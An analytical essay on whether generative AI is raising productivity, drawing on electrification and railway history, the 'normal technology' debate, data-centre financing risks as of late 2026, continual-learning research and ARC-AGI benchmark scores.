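Stephen Brown of the consultancy Capital Economics gives AI much of the credit for productivity growth. Ma (2026) quotes his argument that output in information and communications technology kept rising while employment there fell, even after firms had reversed their excess pandemic hiring. However, this is only one sector, and it includes many of the firms that sell AI, so its output could rise because customers are buying AI rather than because its own staff use it well.

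Other explanations for higher productivity have nothing to do with AI. The Economist points to tighter immigration policy, which has removed workers from farming and construction. If nine workers each produce $100 of output an hour and a tenth worker produces $30, the average is $93. When the tenth worker leaves, the average rises to $100, although nobody has become more productive.

US Federal Reserve staff economists were similarly cautious in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a review mostly completed in June. They judged that AI's effects on productivity and jobs were still small, and that the recent improvement in productivity probably had causes that predate generative AI. Most firms, they noted, were using AI lightly or not at all. They still thought AI would probably have large and lasting effects on productivity. A delay before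 those effects appear would not be unusual for a major technology.

AI has had a more visible effect on spending than on productivity. Oxford Economics' *US AI Tracker* (2026) estimated that AI spending added 0.4 percentage points to US GDP in 2025. But building a data centre adds to GDP whether or not anyone later uses it to work more efficiently.

Stanford's AI100 panel wrote in November that "AI is not yet paying its way", since its economic impact appeared neither in national statistics nor in companies' returns, as Constantin reported. That fairly describes the data so far, but AI could still be having a small effect on productivity that the statistics are too noisy to reveal. The Bureau of Labor Statistics first estimated productivity growth over the year to the third quarter at 2.1%, in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, and raised the estimate to 2.4% a month later. That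 0.3-point revision is more than four times the annual effect Acemoglu predicts. If AI were adding several percentage points to growth each year, the effect would be much harder to miss, and there is no sign of it.

### Value that GDP does not count

People can also benefit from generative AI without producing more. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* estimates that generative AI tools were worth $172 billion a year to US consumers by early 2026. According to Virtual Uncle's summary, that was up from $112 billion a year earlier, and the value to the median user tripled over the same period.

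This is an estimate of consumer surplus, the difference between what something is worth to people and what they pay for it. GDP includes only the payment. If a chatbot is worth $30 a month to someone who pays $20 for it, GDP includes the $20 and the other $10 is surplus. If the chatbot were free, the whole $30 would be surplus and GDP would include none of it. Most of these tools are free or nearly free, so GDP leaves out most of their value to consumers. A free tool can even lower GDP, for example when someone uses it to translate a letter instead of paying a translator.

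The $172 billion is roughly half a percent of US GDP. Adding it to the official figures would not turn ordinary growth into a boom, and comparisons with the past would be unfair unless we also added the value of free search engines, email and maps. The estimate is also less certain than a sales figure, because economists usually measure this kind of value by asking people how much money they would accept to give up a service, and few people have ever had to put a price on a chatbot.

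## Are slow economic effects normal for a major technology?

Four years after ChatGPT appeared, generative AI has had little visible effect on national productivity figures. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientists who call AI a "normal technology", think we should expect this. They predict large effects, but over decades, because people and organisations change more slowly than software. They rely heavily on history, especially the switch from steam to electricity in factories.

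### The normal-technology thesis

In their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so a normal technology can still be a major one. They use the word "normal" to reject the view that AI is something like a new species beyond human control. A reviewer for Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, admired the phrase but predicted it would lead to "constructive misinterpretation".

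The essay separates invention, innovation and diffusion. In *AI as Normal Technology*, the slides for a talk on the essay, Narayanan splits diffusion into early adoption, mostly by individuals, and later adaptation by organisations and institutions. He says each stage has its own limits on speed.

| Stage | Example | Evidence of progress | Limits on speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd into the same ideas |
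| Innovation | A code editor with built-in AI | Trials of how much the product helps | A capable model may not be a reliable product |
| Diffusion: early adoption | People making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Users need time to learn, and some uses are risky |
| Diffusion: adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic statistics | Firms, laws and social norms have to change |

A model can pass the bar exam, for example, but lawyers don't spend their days answering exam questions. To benefit from AI, a law firm needs a product that does not invent court cases, lawyers who know when to trust it, and perhaps new rules about fees and liability. Even then, society may gain little if both sides in a lawsuit use AI to produce twice as many documents, because each side then has twice as much to read.

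Narayanan and Kapoor responded to readers of their essay in September 2025 with a guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They thought many people were mistaken to warm to the essay because GPT-5 had disappointed them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow effects "even if capabilities continue to advance rapidly", so a weak new model does not support their thesis. By the same logic, breakthroughs such as the mathematical proofs of 2026 do not undermine it. They concede that they are more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself, which a later section examines.

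They also describe their central claim, that we should treat AI like other powerful general-purpose technologies, as very weak. This makes it easy to defend but hard to test. AI 2027 describes a scenario in which AI soon overtakes people, whereas they said the world in 2027 would look much like 2025. They decline to describe 2035 or 2045. Until more time passes, the best test of their view is whether earlier technologies behaved as they suggest.

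### What happened when factories switched to electricity

The best-known precedent is the dynamo, or electric generator, which the economic historian Paul David compared to the computer in 1990. *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (David, 2000) dates the first central power stations to 1881. At the end of the 1880s, electric motors made up less than 0.5% of American factories' mechanical power capacity. Their share was about 5% in 1899 and passed 50% only in the 1920s.

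*From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) explains why early electrification achieved so little. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned long metal shafts that hung from the ceiling, and belts carried power from the shafts to the machines. The machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. All the shafts turned all day, even if only a few machines were in use, and a breakdown could stop the whole factory.

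The first factories to electrify replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and kept the shafts and belts. This could not save much, because fuel made up 0.5–3% of the total cost of production. A later arrangement, in which several motors each drove a group of machines, typically cut coal use by 20–25%. On these figures, the fuel saving was at most about 0.75% of total costs.

Much larger gains came when factory owners gave each machine its own motor, an arrangement called unit drive. Without the shafts, owners could arrange machines in the order of production, and cranes could carry materials through the space where the belts had been. In 1901 the engineer F. B. Crocker summarised reports from manufacturers whose output had often risen by 20–30% with the same floor space, machinery and workers. These reports came from early enthusiasts, not controlled trials, but the gains were far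 larger than any possible saving on coal.

The national statistics changed much later. According to figures that Devine reproduces, output per hour in American manufacturing rose by 12% between 1909 and 1919, then by 72% between 1919 and 1929. Output per unit of capital had halved over the previous 40 years, but rose by 52% in the 1920s. David found that this surge, some four decades after the first power stations, was closely linked to the spread of unit drive. Assembly lines spread in the same period, so electric motors probably don't explain the whole surge.

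Factory owners had a good reason to delay switching to electric motors. Faster, Please!'s *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* quotes David's explanation that it did not pay to replace factories that still worked. People building new factories could design them around motors from the start, and several did in the 1890s. At the other extreme, Devine mentions a shoe factory in Maine that kept its overhead shafts until 1962.

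Steam also took a long time to produce economic gains. According to the IMF (2025), the economic historian Nicholas Crafts found that they came only after 1830, more than half a century after James Watt began selling his improved engine. At first, the industries that used steam were too small to affect the economy as a whole.

Computers seemed to repeat the pattern. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." David replied that computers were then about as widespread in the American economy as electric power had been in factories around 1900. US productivity growth picked up in the late 1990s but slowed again in the mid-2000s, so computers raised growth for less time than optimists had hoped.

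### The productivity J-curve

Reorganising a firm costs money before it brings any benefit, and official statistics miss much of what the money buys. Statisticians count a new machine as investment, but they mostly leave out the value a firm gains when its staff spend a year redesigning procedures and retraining colleagues. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) show in *The Productivity J-Curve* that official figures can therefore understate productivity growth in a technology's early years and overstate it later. On a chart, measured productivity dips and then climbs, like the letter J.

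Suppose a firm has 100 workers who each make goods worth $100,000 a year. For one year, ten of them stop making goods and redesign the firm's work. After that, all 100 make goods again, and each makes 10% more than before. The last column of the table values the redesign at what the ten workers would otherwise have produced.

| Year | Workers making goods | Value of goods | Measured output per worker | Output per worker, counting the redesign |
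|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | $10 million | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| During | 90 | $9 million | $90,000 | $100,000 |
| After | 100 | $11 million | $110,000 | $110,000 |

Measured productivity falls by 10% and then jumps by 22%. If the redesign is counted as output, productivity stays level and then rises by 10%. Part of that 10% is the return on the $1 million the firm invested in the redesign.

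Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated that U.S. total factor productivity at the end of 2017 would be 15.9% higher than the official level if hidden investment related to computer hardware and software were counted. That is a large correction, but if the gap had built up evenly over 40 years, it would have added less than 0.4 percentage points to annual growth.

The J-curve makes it risky to dismiss a technology because of poor early figures, but people can also use it to excuse a failure. If the redesign in the example had been a mistake, the firm's second-year figures would look the same, but they would never rise afterwards. Anyone who explains weak statistics this way needs separate evidence that firms are investing in reorganisation and that the investment works. Measurement problems can also turn out to be small. David found that the growth of industries whose output is hard to measure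 explained at most about 12% of the productivity slowdown of the late twentieth century.

### Two earlier kinds of AI

Expert systems, programs that applied rules programmers had drawn from human specialists, were a commercial success in the 1980s. The best known, XCON, checked customers' orders at the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation and worked out which components each machine needed. By the mid-1980s it was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year. Other large firms built their own expert systems, and a small industry emerged to sell them software and specialised computers.

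But an expert system did not learn, so someone had to change the rules whenever the company's products changed. In 1987 Elliot Soloway and colleagues reported that XCON had 6,200 rules and that about half of them changed every year. The market for the specialised computers collapsed the same year, and investors lost interest in AI. Rule-based software survived in narrow jobs such as screening loan applications. More time would not have made expert systems as transformative as electricity, because each new use required nearly as much expert labour as the last.

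Language models do not have this weakness, since they learn from text and one model can serve thousands of purposes. But if every new use requires its own long round of testing and correction, generative AI could face a similar cost problem.

Driverless cars took the opposite course, succeeding slowly after early disappointment. In 2012 Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said that ordinary people would be able to use them within five years. In 2019 Elon Musk promised more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. Both predictions were wrong, but Waymo, Google's sister company, opened a service without human drivers to the public around Phoenix in October 2020, and by April 2025 it was providing more than 250,000 paid rides a week. The early forecasts were too optimistic, but anyone who dismissed the technology in 2018 because of its missed deadlines would have been mistaken.

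Narayanan uses driverless cars to show how slow adoption can hold back invention. A developer needs experience on real roads to make a car safe, but can't put many cars on the road until they are safe. He thinks AI will increasingly face the same problem, because it has already learned what it can from the internet and now has to learn by doing. Even Waymo's success is still modest in economic terms. Uber, by comparison, was arranging more than 200 million trips a week in 2024. A technology can also succeed while many of the companies that invest in it fail. General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi company, Cruise, in December 2024, a year after one of Cruise's cars dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco.

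### The danger of choosing only successful precedents

People compare AI to electricity partly because electricity succeeded. Unsuccessful technologies also have little economic effect in their early years, but few people remember them well enough to use them as precedents. If one in ten heavily promoted technologies eventually transforms the economy, and 90% of those and all of the others have little effect in their first four years, then a technology with little effect after four years still has about a 9% chance of transforming the economy, down from 10% at the start.

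So generative AI's weak early effect is poor evidence of failure, though it isn't evidence of a coming boom either. Whether AI looks fast or slow compared with electricity also depends on the starting date. Four years after the first power stations, inventors were only just introducing the first reliable electric motors of more than one horsepower, which makes AI look fast. If we count from the first AI programs of the 1950s, AI looks slower than electricity.

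David was more careful with his analogy than some people who borrow it. He warned that a society can put resources into "blind alleys", and that nothing about the spread of a new technology is "foreordained". He also recalled the promise that nuclear power would be "too cheap to meter". Nuclear power has proved lasting and useful, and now supplies about 9% of the world's electricity, but it fell far short of that promise.

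Precedents can also lead us to underestimate a new technology. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that reasoning from past technologies, taken to its limit, would rule out any change larger than those already seen. It contends that earlier inventions gave people better tools for mental work, whereas AI imitates that work itself. On this view, slow early effects show only that institutions are slow, and electricity may be the wrong comparison no matter how long AI takes to spread.

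### Has generative AI spread faster than earlier technologies?

Many critics of the normal-technology thesis point out that people took up generative AI faster than the personal computer, with nearly 53% of the population using it within three years. According to Stanford HAI, the rate ranges from 64% in the United Arab Emirates and 61% in Singapore to 28.3% in the United States. Another survey found that 40% of American adults were already using it in August 2024, so the two surveys must define use differently.

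Narayanan and Kapoor reply that access and occasional use are different from deep use. The 2024 survey, which they also cite, found that generative AI assisted with only 0.5–3.5% of all working hours. If AI saved a quarter of the time in those hours, labour productivity would rise by just 0.125–0.875%. They add that a personal computer was a major expense, whereas anyone can try a chatbot for free. They think generative AI may even have spread more slowly than the personal computer when measured by hours of use.

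Their guide in AI as Normal Technology gives other examples. Most American doctors in a survey said they used AI, but this included software that transcribes their notes. The share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024. Almost a year after OpenAI released its first reasoning models, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users chose one on any given day.

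That last example also shows how quickly people can start using more advanced features. GPT-5 began switching people to a reasoning model automatically when a question seemed to need it. Within days, according to Altman, the share of free users who used a reasoning model each day rose from under 1% to 7%. The product had made the choice for them, so they had not learned a new skill or changed their habits.

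The guide also played down ChatGPT's early growth because it had apparently taken a year to go from 100 million users to 200 million. But OpenAI reported 800 million weekly users in October 2025, so growth continued after the curious had tried it. *AI is Not Normal Technology* adds that surveys of adults leave out companies that build models into their own software, and probably miss the heaviest users. It considers social media, search engines and smartphones, which all took off within years, fairer comparisons than the personal computer.

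Use inside firms supports Narayanan and Kapoor more clearly. In its 2026 report, Stanford HAI found that the share of organisations deploying AI agents was still in single digits in nearly every business function. There are exceptions, such as OpenAI's research staff, whose agents already run for more hours than the staff work. But these are experts using their own company's tools on work well suited to those tools, much like the electrical manufacturers that were among the first to run their factories on electric motors.

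### Can AI shorten the delay?

Electrification required power stations, wires, motors and often new buildings. People can use a chatbot on phones and computers they already own, and its developer can give every user a better model overnight. AI should therefore face a much shorter delay than the one electrification faced while old factories wore out.

The economist Jack Triplett raised a similar objection to David's comparison of computers with electricity, arguing that it was worthless because the price of computers had fallen so much faster. David replied that the pace of economic change depends less on the price of a technology than on how hard it is to change everything around it. The same reply applies to language models, however fast their price falls. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of air traffic control, which still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology even though everyone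 can see the harm caused by the delay.

However, new organisations can sometimes replace old ones that do not change. Offsetting Behaviour's *Recursive technology, non-recursive adoption, and Schumpeterian displacement* (2026) discusses an argument from the trading firm Citadel Securities that rapid self-improvement in AI would not make firms adopt it any faster. Schumpeterian displacement, named after the economist Joseph Schumpeter, is the process by which new firms drive out established ones. A new accounting firm could build its work around agents from the first day, as the factory builders of the 1890s did with motors. This would be harder in medicine or aviation, where a newcomer needs the same licences as everyone else.

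AI may also do some of the reorganising itself, which electric motors could not. An agent can rewrite old software, draft new procedures and train staff. But the work that agents cannot speed up would then limit how fast the reorganisation could go, as laboratory work limits drug development. A hospital that reorganised around AI would still need clinical trials, negotiations with staff and new rules. To go much faster, it would have to shorten the trials or persuade doctors and regulators to accept weaker evidence.

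The two sides disagree less about the next decade than their titles suggest. *AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably "closer to right than wrong" on whether the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035. It mainly disagrees with them about what happens after that, when institutions have had time to adapt and AI might be able to do almost any job.

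## Would a financial crash show that the technology had failed?

If firms take decades to reorganise around generative AI, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, the benefits may come too late for the people now paying for data centres. Lenders want their money back within years, and the chips go out of date about as fast. Investors could therefore lose a lot of money even if the technology later succeeds.

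### The bill in late 2026

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent more than $210 billion on buildings and equipment in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). They expected to spend $720–740 billion over the full year. Some of this spending has little to do with AI, since Amazon also builds warehouses. TrendForce analysts forecast that nine large cloud companies, including these four, will spend more than $1.5 trillion in 2027, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*.

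Much of the money is borrowed. The Bank of England estimated that the largest cloud companies would issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, according to Dow Jones' *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). It put their total debts and off-balance-sheet commitments, such as guarantees to other firms, at over $4 trillion. The Bank's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warned that trouble in one part of the financial system was now more likely to spread.

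Financing is circular when, for example, a chipmaker invests $10 billion in an AI developer that spends the money on the chipmaker's chips. The chipmaker reports $10 billion in sales, though no outside customer has paid for anything. If the developer fails, the chipmaker loses both its investment and a customer.

The two leading independent developers are in very different positions. The table combines third-quarter figures from *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) and *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026).

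| Third quarter of 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $10 billion | $17 billion |
| Growth since the second quarter | almost 50% | about 47% |
| Adjusted operating result | $10.9 billion loss | about $2.5 billion profit |

The revenue figures are not fully comparable because Anthropic counts all sales made through its cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its share of some such sales. Anthropic's adjusted profit leaves out stock-based pay and some charitable costs. With those included, the company had an operating loss of $567 million.

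Technology shares fell sharply in the autumn. In one week of November, companies in the Nasdaq index lost more than $4 trillion in market value, Dow Jones reported, though prices then partly recovered. On 4 December the index fell 2.4%, to 24,187. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026) reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue, a recent month's sales multiplied by twelve, had stayed at about $50 billion for two months. That was nearly 20% below the company's target for the fourth quarter.

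However, investors have not abandoned AI. Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion in its initial public offering in November (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*). The shares closed 17% above their offer price on a day when US indexes hit seven-month lows (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*).

### How much revenue would one year's spending need?

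Suppose the four cloud companies spend $730 billion in a year, all of it on AI data centres. Chips and other equipment make up about 80% of a data centre's cost, according to Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*. That is $584 billion, which leaves $146 billion for buildings and power connections. The revenue needed each year is then:

(equipment cost ÷ its lifetime + building cost ÷ its lifetime + running costs) ÷ (1 − margin)

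If the equipment lasts five years and the buildings 20, the equipment costs $117 billion a year and the buildings $7 billion. If electricity, repairs and staff cost another $40 billion a year, the total is $164 billion. If 30% of revenue also has to be left over for profit and other costs, such as researchers' pay and interest, that $164 billion can be only 70% of revenue. The people and firms who use the AI would then have to pay $234 billion a year.

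| Assumptions | Revenue needed each year |
|---|---|
| Equipment lasts 5 years, $40 billion running costs, 30% margin | $234 billion |
| Equipment lasts 3 years | $346 billion |
| Equipment lasts 8 years | $172 billion |
| Running costs of $80 billion | $292 billion |
| Margin of 50% | $328 billion |
| Margin of 10% | $182 billion |
| 3 years, $80 billion and 50% together | $564 billion |
| 8 years, $20 billion and 10% together | $111 billion |

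OpenAI's annualised revenue and four times Anthropic's third-quarter revenue add up to about $118 billion, enough to cover only the last row. But Google and Microsoft also sell AI services, and Meta uses AI to sell more advertising.

The table covers only one year's construction. If the companies spent $730 billion every year, after five years they would have five years' worth of equipment in use at once, and the revenue needed would be about $1.2 trillion a year. In 2023, Marcus doubted that the industry would ever earn $1 trillion a year, which is less than investors would need on these assumptions.

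### Two readings of the accounts

Sceptics point to OpenAI, which spent about $2.09 for every dollar it took in. Its loss grew while its revenue rose by half. *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) adds that in October the company reported annualised revenue $20 billion lower than the figure it had given investors a month before. The difference is less damaging than it sounds because, according to Axios, the higher figure counted sales through partners in full, as Anthropic does.

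Anthropic's risk lies in its contracts. AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) reports that the company has committed to spend $895.4 billion, mostly on compute and infrastructure, with $70 billion due within 12 months. That $70 billion is slightly more than a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate. Tully found that Anthropic cannot cancel 70%, by value, of its largest infrastructure deals. But Kahn (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that many of Anthropic's customers can cut their use or leave with little or no notice.

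The developers argue that demand is growing fast enough to cover their spending. Anthropic's quarterly revenue was 12 times that of a year earlier. At the end of 2025 it earned less than 70 cents for every dollar it spent on compute, and by the second quarter of 2026 it earned more than two dollars. OpenAI's losses fell from 150% of revenue in the second quarter to 109% in the third.

Anthropic also seems to be short of compute. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company spent $5 billion on short-term capacity in the third quarter. Anthropic says this capacity costs significantly more than capacity under its long contracts, so a company with idle data centres would not buy it.

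Flat revenue doesn't necessarily mean flat demand either. OpenAI has cut its prices aggressively, and if prices fall by 20% while use grows by 25%, revenue stays the same. Such a price war helps customers at investors' expense. The accounts are therefore strong evidence that people want the technology, but they don't show whether its sellers can charge enough to pay for the data centres.

### What survived the railway and internet crashes

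British investors put large sums into railways in the 1840s. The mathematician Andrew Odlyzko estimates that railway investment peaked at about 7% of national income in 1847. By comparison, the four cloud companies' spending in 2026 is a little over 2% of US GDP. Buyers of railway shares typically paid a small deposit and owed the rest as construction went on, so many had to keep paying while their shares fell. By 1850 railway shares had lost about two-thirds of their value, but the network had grown from about 2,400 miles at the end of 1845 to about 6,100, and passenger numbers had roughly doubled.

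The internet crash was just as hard on shareholders. The Nasdaq fell by 78% between March 2000 and October 2002, and did not regain its peak until 2015. But the number of internet users worldwide rose from about 400 million in 2000 to about a billion in 2005. Global Crossing, which had laid cables under the oceans, went bankrupt in 2002. Its new owners bought the network for a small fraction of what it had cost to build and kept using it.

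In both cases, investors correctly predicted that people would use the technology but misjudged how much profit it would bring, when, or to whom. But a crash does not show that a technology will go on to transform the economy. Shares in British bicycle makers lost most of their value in the late 1890s, and the bicycle proved popular and lasting but did not transform the economy.

### Chips lose value faster than track or cable

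The main weakness in comparing AI with railways and cables is that most AI equipment goes out of date much sooner. Trains could still use a bankrupt company's embankments a century later, and optical fibre laid in 2000 could be unused for years and still serve customers. If demand for AI arrived five years late, a new owner could still use the buildings and power connections, but most of the $584 billion of equipment in the worked example would be out of date.

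The example's assumption that equipment earns the same amount every year is also optimistic. The price of a given level of AI performance is falling quickly, and newer chips do more work for the same electricity. If the equipment's earnings fell by 30% a year, the data centres would have to bring in about $423 billion in their first year to earn the same total over five years.

On the other hand, much of the fibre laid in the late 1990s sat unused for years, while Anthropic is paying extra for chips it can use now. Once someone has bought the chips, it makes sense to run them as long as sales cover the running costs, which are $40 billion a year in the example. If the first owner went bankrupt and a buyer paid 30% of the original cost, the revenue needed for the same margin would fall from $234 billion a year to about $110 billion. A crash could therefore make AI cheaper to use for as long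 as the existing chips lasted.

### How a crash could slow progress

A crash would hurt the training of new models more than the running of existing ones. OpenAI's adjusted costs were about $20.9 billion in the third quarter. If investors stopped covering its losses and its revenue stayed the same, it would have to cut costs by more than half. Research would be an obvious place to cut, because customers pay for the models a company already has. Anthropic could last longer without new investment, because it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, before it sold shares to the public.

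The cloud companies would not stop building altogether. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2025) cited industry estimates that AI infrastructure could cost more than $5 trillion over five years, with about half of the money coming from outside the companies. Losing all the outside money would still leave about $500 billion a year. The true figure would be lower because part of the cloud companies' own income comes from AI developers who pay them with investors' money. For example, close to half of OpenAI's $34 billion of costs in 2025 went to Microsoft, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, which relied on press reports of OpenAI's audited accounts.

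A crash could slow scaling considerably. If compute grew 1.5-fold a year instead of the recent 2.5-fold, a hundredfold increase would take more than 11 years instead of five. Researchers would also have less compute for the experiments that lead to better methods. However, the shortage might lead them to find more efficient methods, and surviving companies could buy chips cheaply from failed ones.

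This slowdown would look much like the technical plateau that sceptics predict. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to check whether a given increase in compute still improved models as much as before. If it did, a lack of money would be the cause, and progress could speed up again when investors returned.

### If nobody ever trained a better model

Running existing models is much cheaper than developing new ones, at least for Anthropic. Kahn reports that Anthropic earned $16.28 billion in the first half of 2026 and spent $2.4 billion on serving customers. He lists another $9.7 billion for research compute and infrastructure. Tully's figures imply a total compute bill of only about $10 billion, so the $9.7 billion may include the cost of serving customers. Either way, serving customers took no more than about a quarter of the total.

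If progress stopped, Anthropic's revenue would probably not stay so far above its serving costs for long. Customers pay extra for the best model, and rivals would have time to catch up. Open-weight models, which people can run on their own or rented computers, would remain available even if every company that trained them went bankrupt. Competition would push prices down towards the cost of running the models. That would disappoint shareholders, but programmers and customer-support workers would keep their AI assistants and might pay less for them.

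The models would slowly become dated. An agent can look up recent news, but it would struggle more and more with programming languages and tools invented after its training. Attackers would have years to study the weaknesses of models that nobody was replacing. Even so, firms could keep reorganising around the models for years. The promised systems that match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines would not arrive, and generative AI would end up somewhere between Marcus's useful tool and Narayanan and Kapoor's normal technology.

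## What abilities do critics say are missing?

Narayanan and Kapoor attribute generative AI's small economic effect to how slowly organisations change. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, attributes it to the models' limitations. He argues that skilled immigrants fit into an economy almost immediately, so an AI that could do their jobs would too. Other critics also think the models lack something basic, but they disagree about what it is and how to supply it.

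### Learning on the job

Patel says the missing ability is continual learning, which means learning while you work. He describes a biologist who examines slides to decide whether a dot is a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only resembles one. An AI researcher told her it would be easy to train a network to do this. But each laboratory prepares its slides differently, and a typical job involves a hundred such small judgements a day. Building a training programme for each one would cost more than it saved, whereas a person learns them from a few corrections.

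Patel also points out that developers pay for environments in which models practice using browsers and spreadsheets. This would be a waste of money if models were about to learn on the job. One reply is that teaching a skill once is cheaper than teaching it in every office. Patel accepts this for common tools, but not for skills that only one company needs.

In Patel's interview *Richard Sutton* (2025), Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued that language models learn what a person would say, not what will happen, and that they don't change when something unexpected happens. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he and Javed, his co-founder at the company Oak Lab, added that the world is vastly more complex than any mind, so a mind's knowledge is always a rough approximation and has to keep adjusting to whichever part of the world the mind is in.

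### Why new training can erase old skills

Developers could keep adjusting a model's weights, the numbers inside the network, after each user correction. The obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which new training damages what the network learned earlier.

For example, a tiny network might have two weights, *a* and *b*. It multiplies its first input by *a* and its second by *b*, then adds the results. It has learned to answer 1 when the inputs are 1 and 0, with *a* = 1 and *b* = 0. Now it has to learn to answer 3 when both inputs are 1. Its current answer is 1, which is 2 too low. Ordinary training divides the correction equally between the weights, which gives *a* = 2 and *b* = 1. The new answer is right, but the answer for inputs 1 and 0 has changed from 1 to 2. If training had left *a* alone and raised *b* to 2, both answers would be right.

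To prevent forgetting, Sutton proposes giving every weight its own learning speed, which the system would work out from experience. Most weights would then barely change when a new example arrived. The system would also keep adding new units to the network on trial and testing whether they helped. Sutton calls forgetting "totally curable", but the evidence is still thin. His group's best-known method, continual backpropagation, resets units that the network hardly uses. It mainly addresses a related problem, which is that networks gradually lose the ability to learn anything new. The published tests covered image classification and simulated robots, using networks much smaller than a commercial language model.

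*Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) describes other, older remedies that penalise changes to important weights, mix old examples with new ones, or add fresh capacity to the network. Javed says that Cursor, the code editor, already updates its autocomplete model from its customers' behaviour. Cursor uses large batches from many customers, which limits the damage but cannot teach one person's copy something specific.

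### How far can memory replace learning?

An agent can also store its experience as text instead of updating its weights. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches. The researchers gave a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, 109 tasks in four settings, such as one code repository or one database. They scored the agent on each task before it could learn from that task, so any gain had to come from earlier ones.

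Without learning, the agent succeeded 28.8% of the time. When it could reread its past attempts, the best version reached 49.4%. Updating its weights as well raised this to 51.6%. Memory provided most of the gain, but agents with memory often skipped inspecting the current task and checking their work. Reinforcement learning restored some of these habits. However, an automatic grader marked every attempt, and few workplaces offer such clear feedback.

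*Learning on the Job* (2026) also found large gains from memory. An agent that stored corrections succeeded 2.6 times as often as one that could only consult fixed documents, and it solved 22 of 84 tasks that it had previously failed.

An AI agent's memory becomes harder to manage as it grows. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) warns that a rule learned from one kind of programming error can end up in the instructions for unrelated errors. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) argues that better management of the stored notes could solve such problems without changing the model's weights. But *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) found that special memory systems did worse than simply leaving past experience in the text the model reads. Agents of both kinds often read too much into what they had just seen, or failed to reuse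 what they had learned.

Many people in the industry expect quick progress. The newsletter Interconnects called Patel's complaint "a systems problem rather than a learning problem", meaning that models mostly need better access to the right information. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, Anthropic's Amodei suggested in August 2025 that continual learning was easier than it seemed, and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. The published studies fall well short of such a solution. Patel expected developers to release something in 2026 that they would call continual learning, but thought human-level continual learning might take another five to ten years.

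A fair test would use the conditions in *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026), where the system learns throughout, is never reset, and isn't told where one task ends and the next begins. If an agent with fixed weights worked this way for a year and improved as much as a new employee, Sutton would be wrong that the weights need to change. He would be right if the agent stopped improving once its notes grew long, while a system that updated its weights kept getting better.

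### Learning from a few examples

François Chollet, a French computer scientist, defines intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills, so a high score is little evidence of intelligence if it took enormous practice. In 2019 he published a set of puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, to measure this. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. For instance, if every enclosed hole turns yellow in three examples, the solver should fill the holes in a fourth grid with yellow.

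ARC-AGI-2, from 2025, has harder rules. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two to ten members of the public tried each puzzle, and at least two of them solved it. This shows that people can solve the puzzles without training, but not that a typical person would solve them all. ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, replaces the grids with small games that have no instructions. The player has to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. The score also depends on how many actions the player needs.

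| Version | Date | System | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 97.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | November 2025 | Best competition entry | 24% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 90.4% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, standard set-up | 62.7% |
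| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's set-up | 99.9% |

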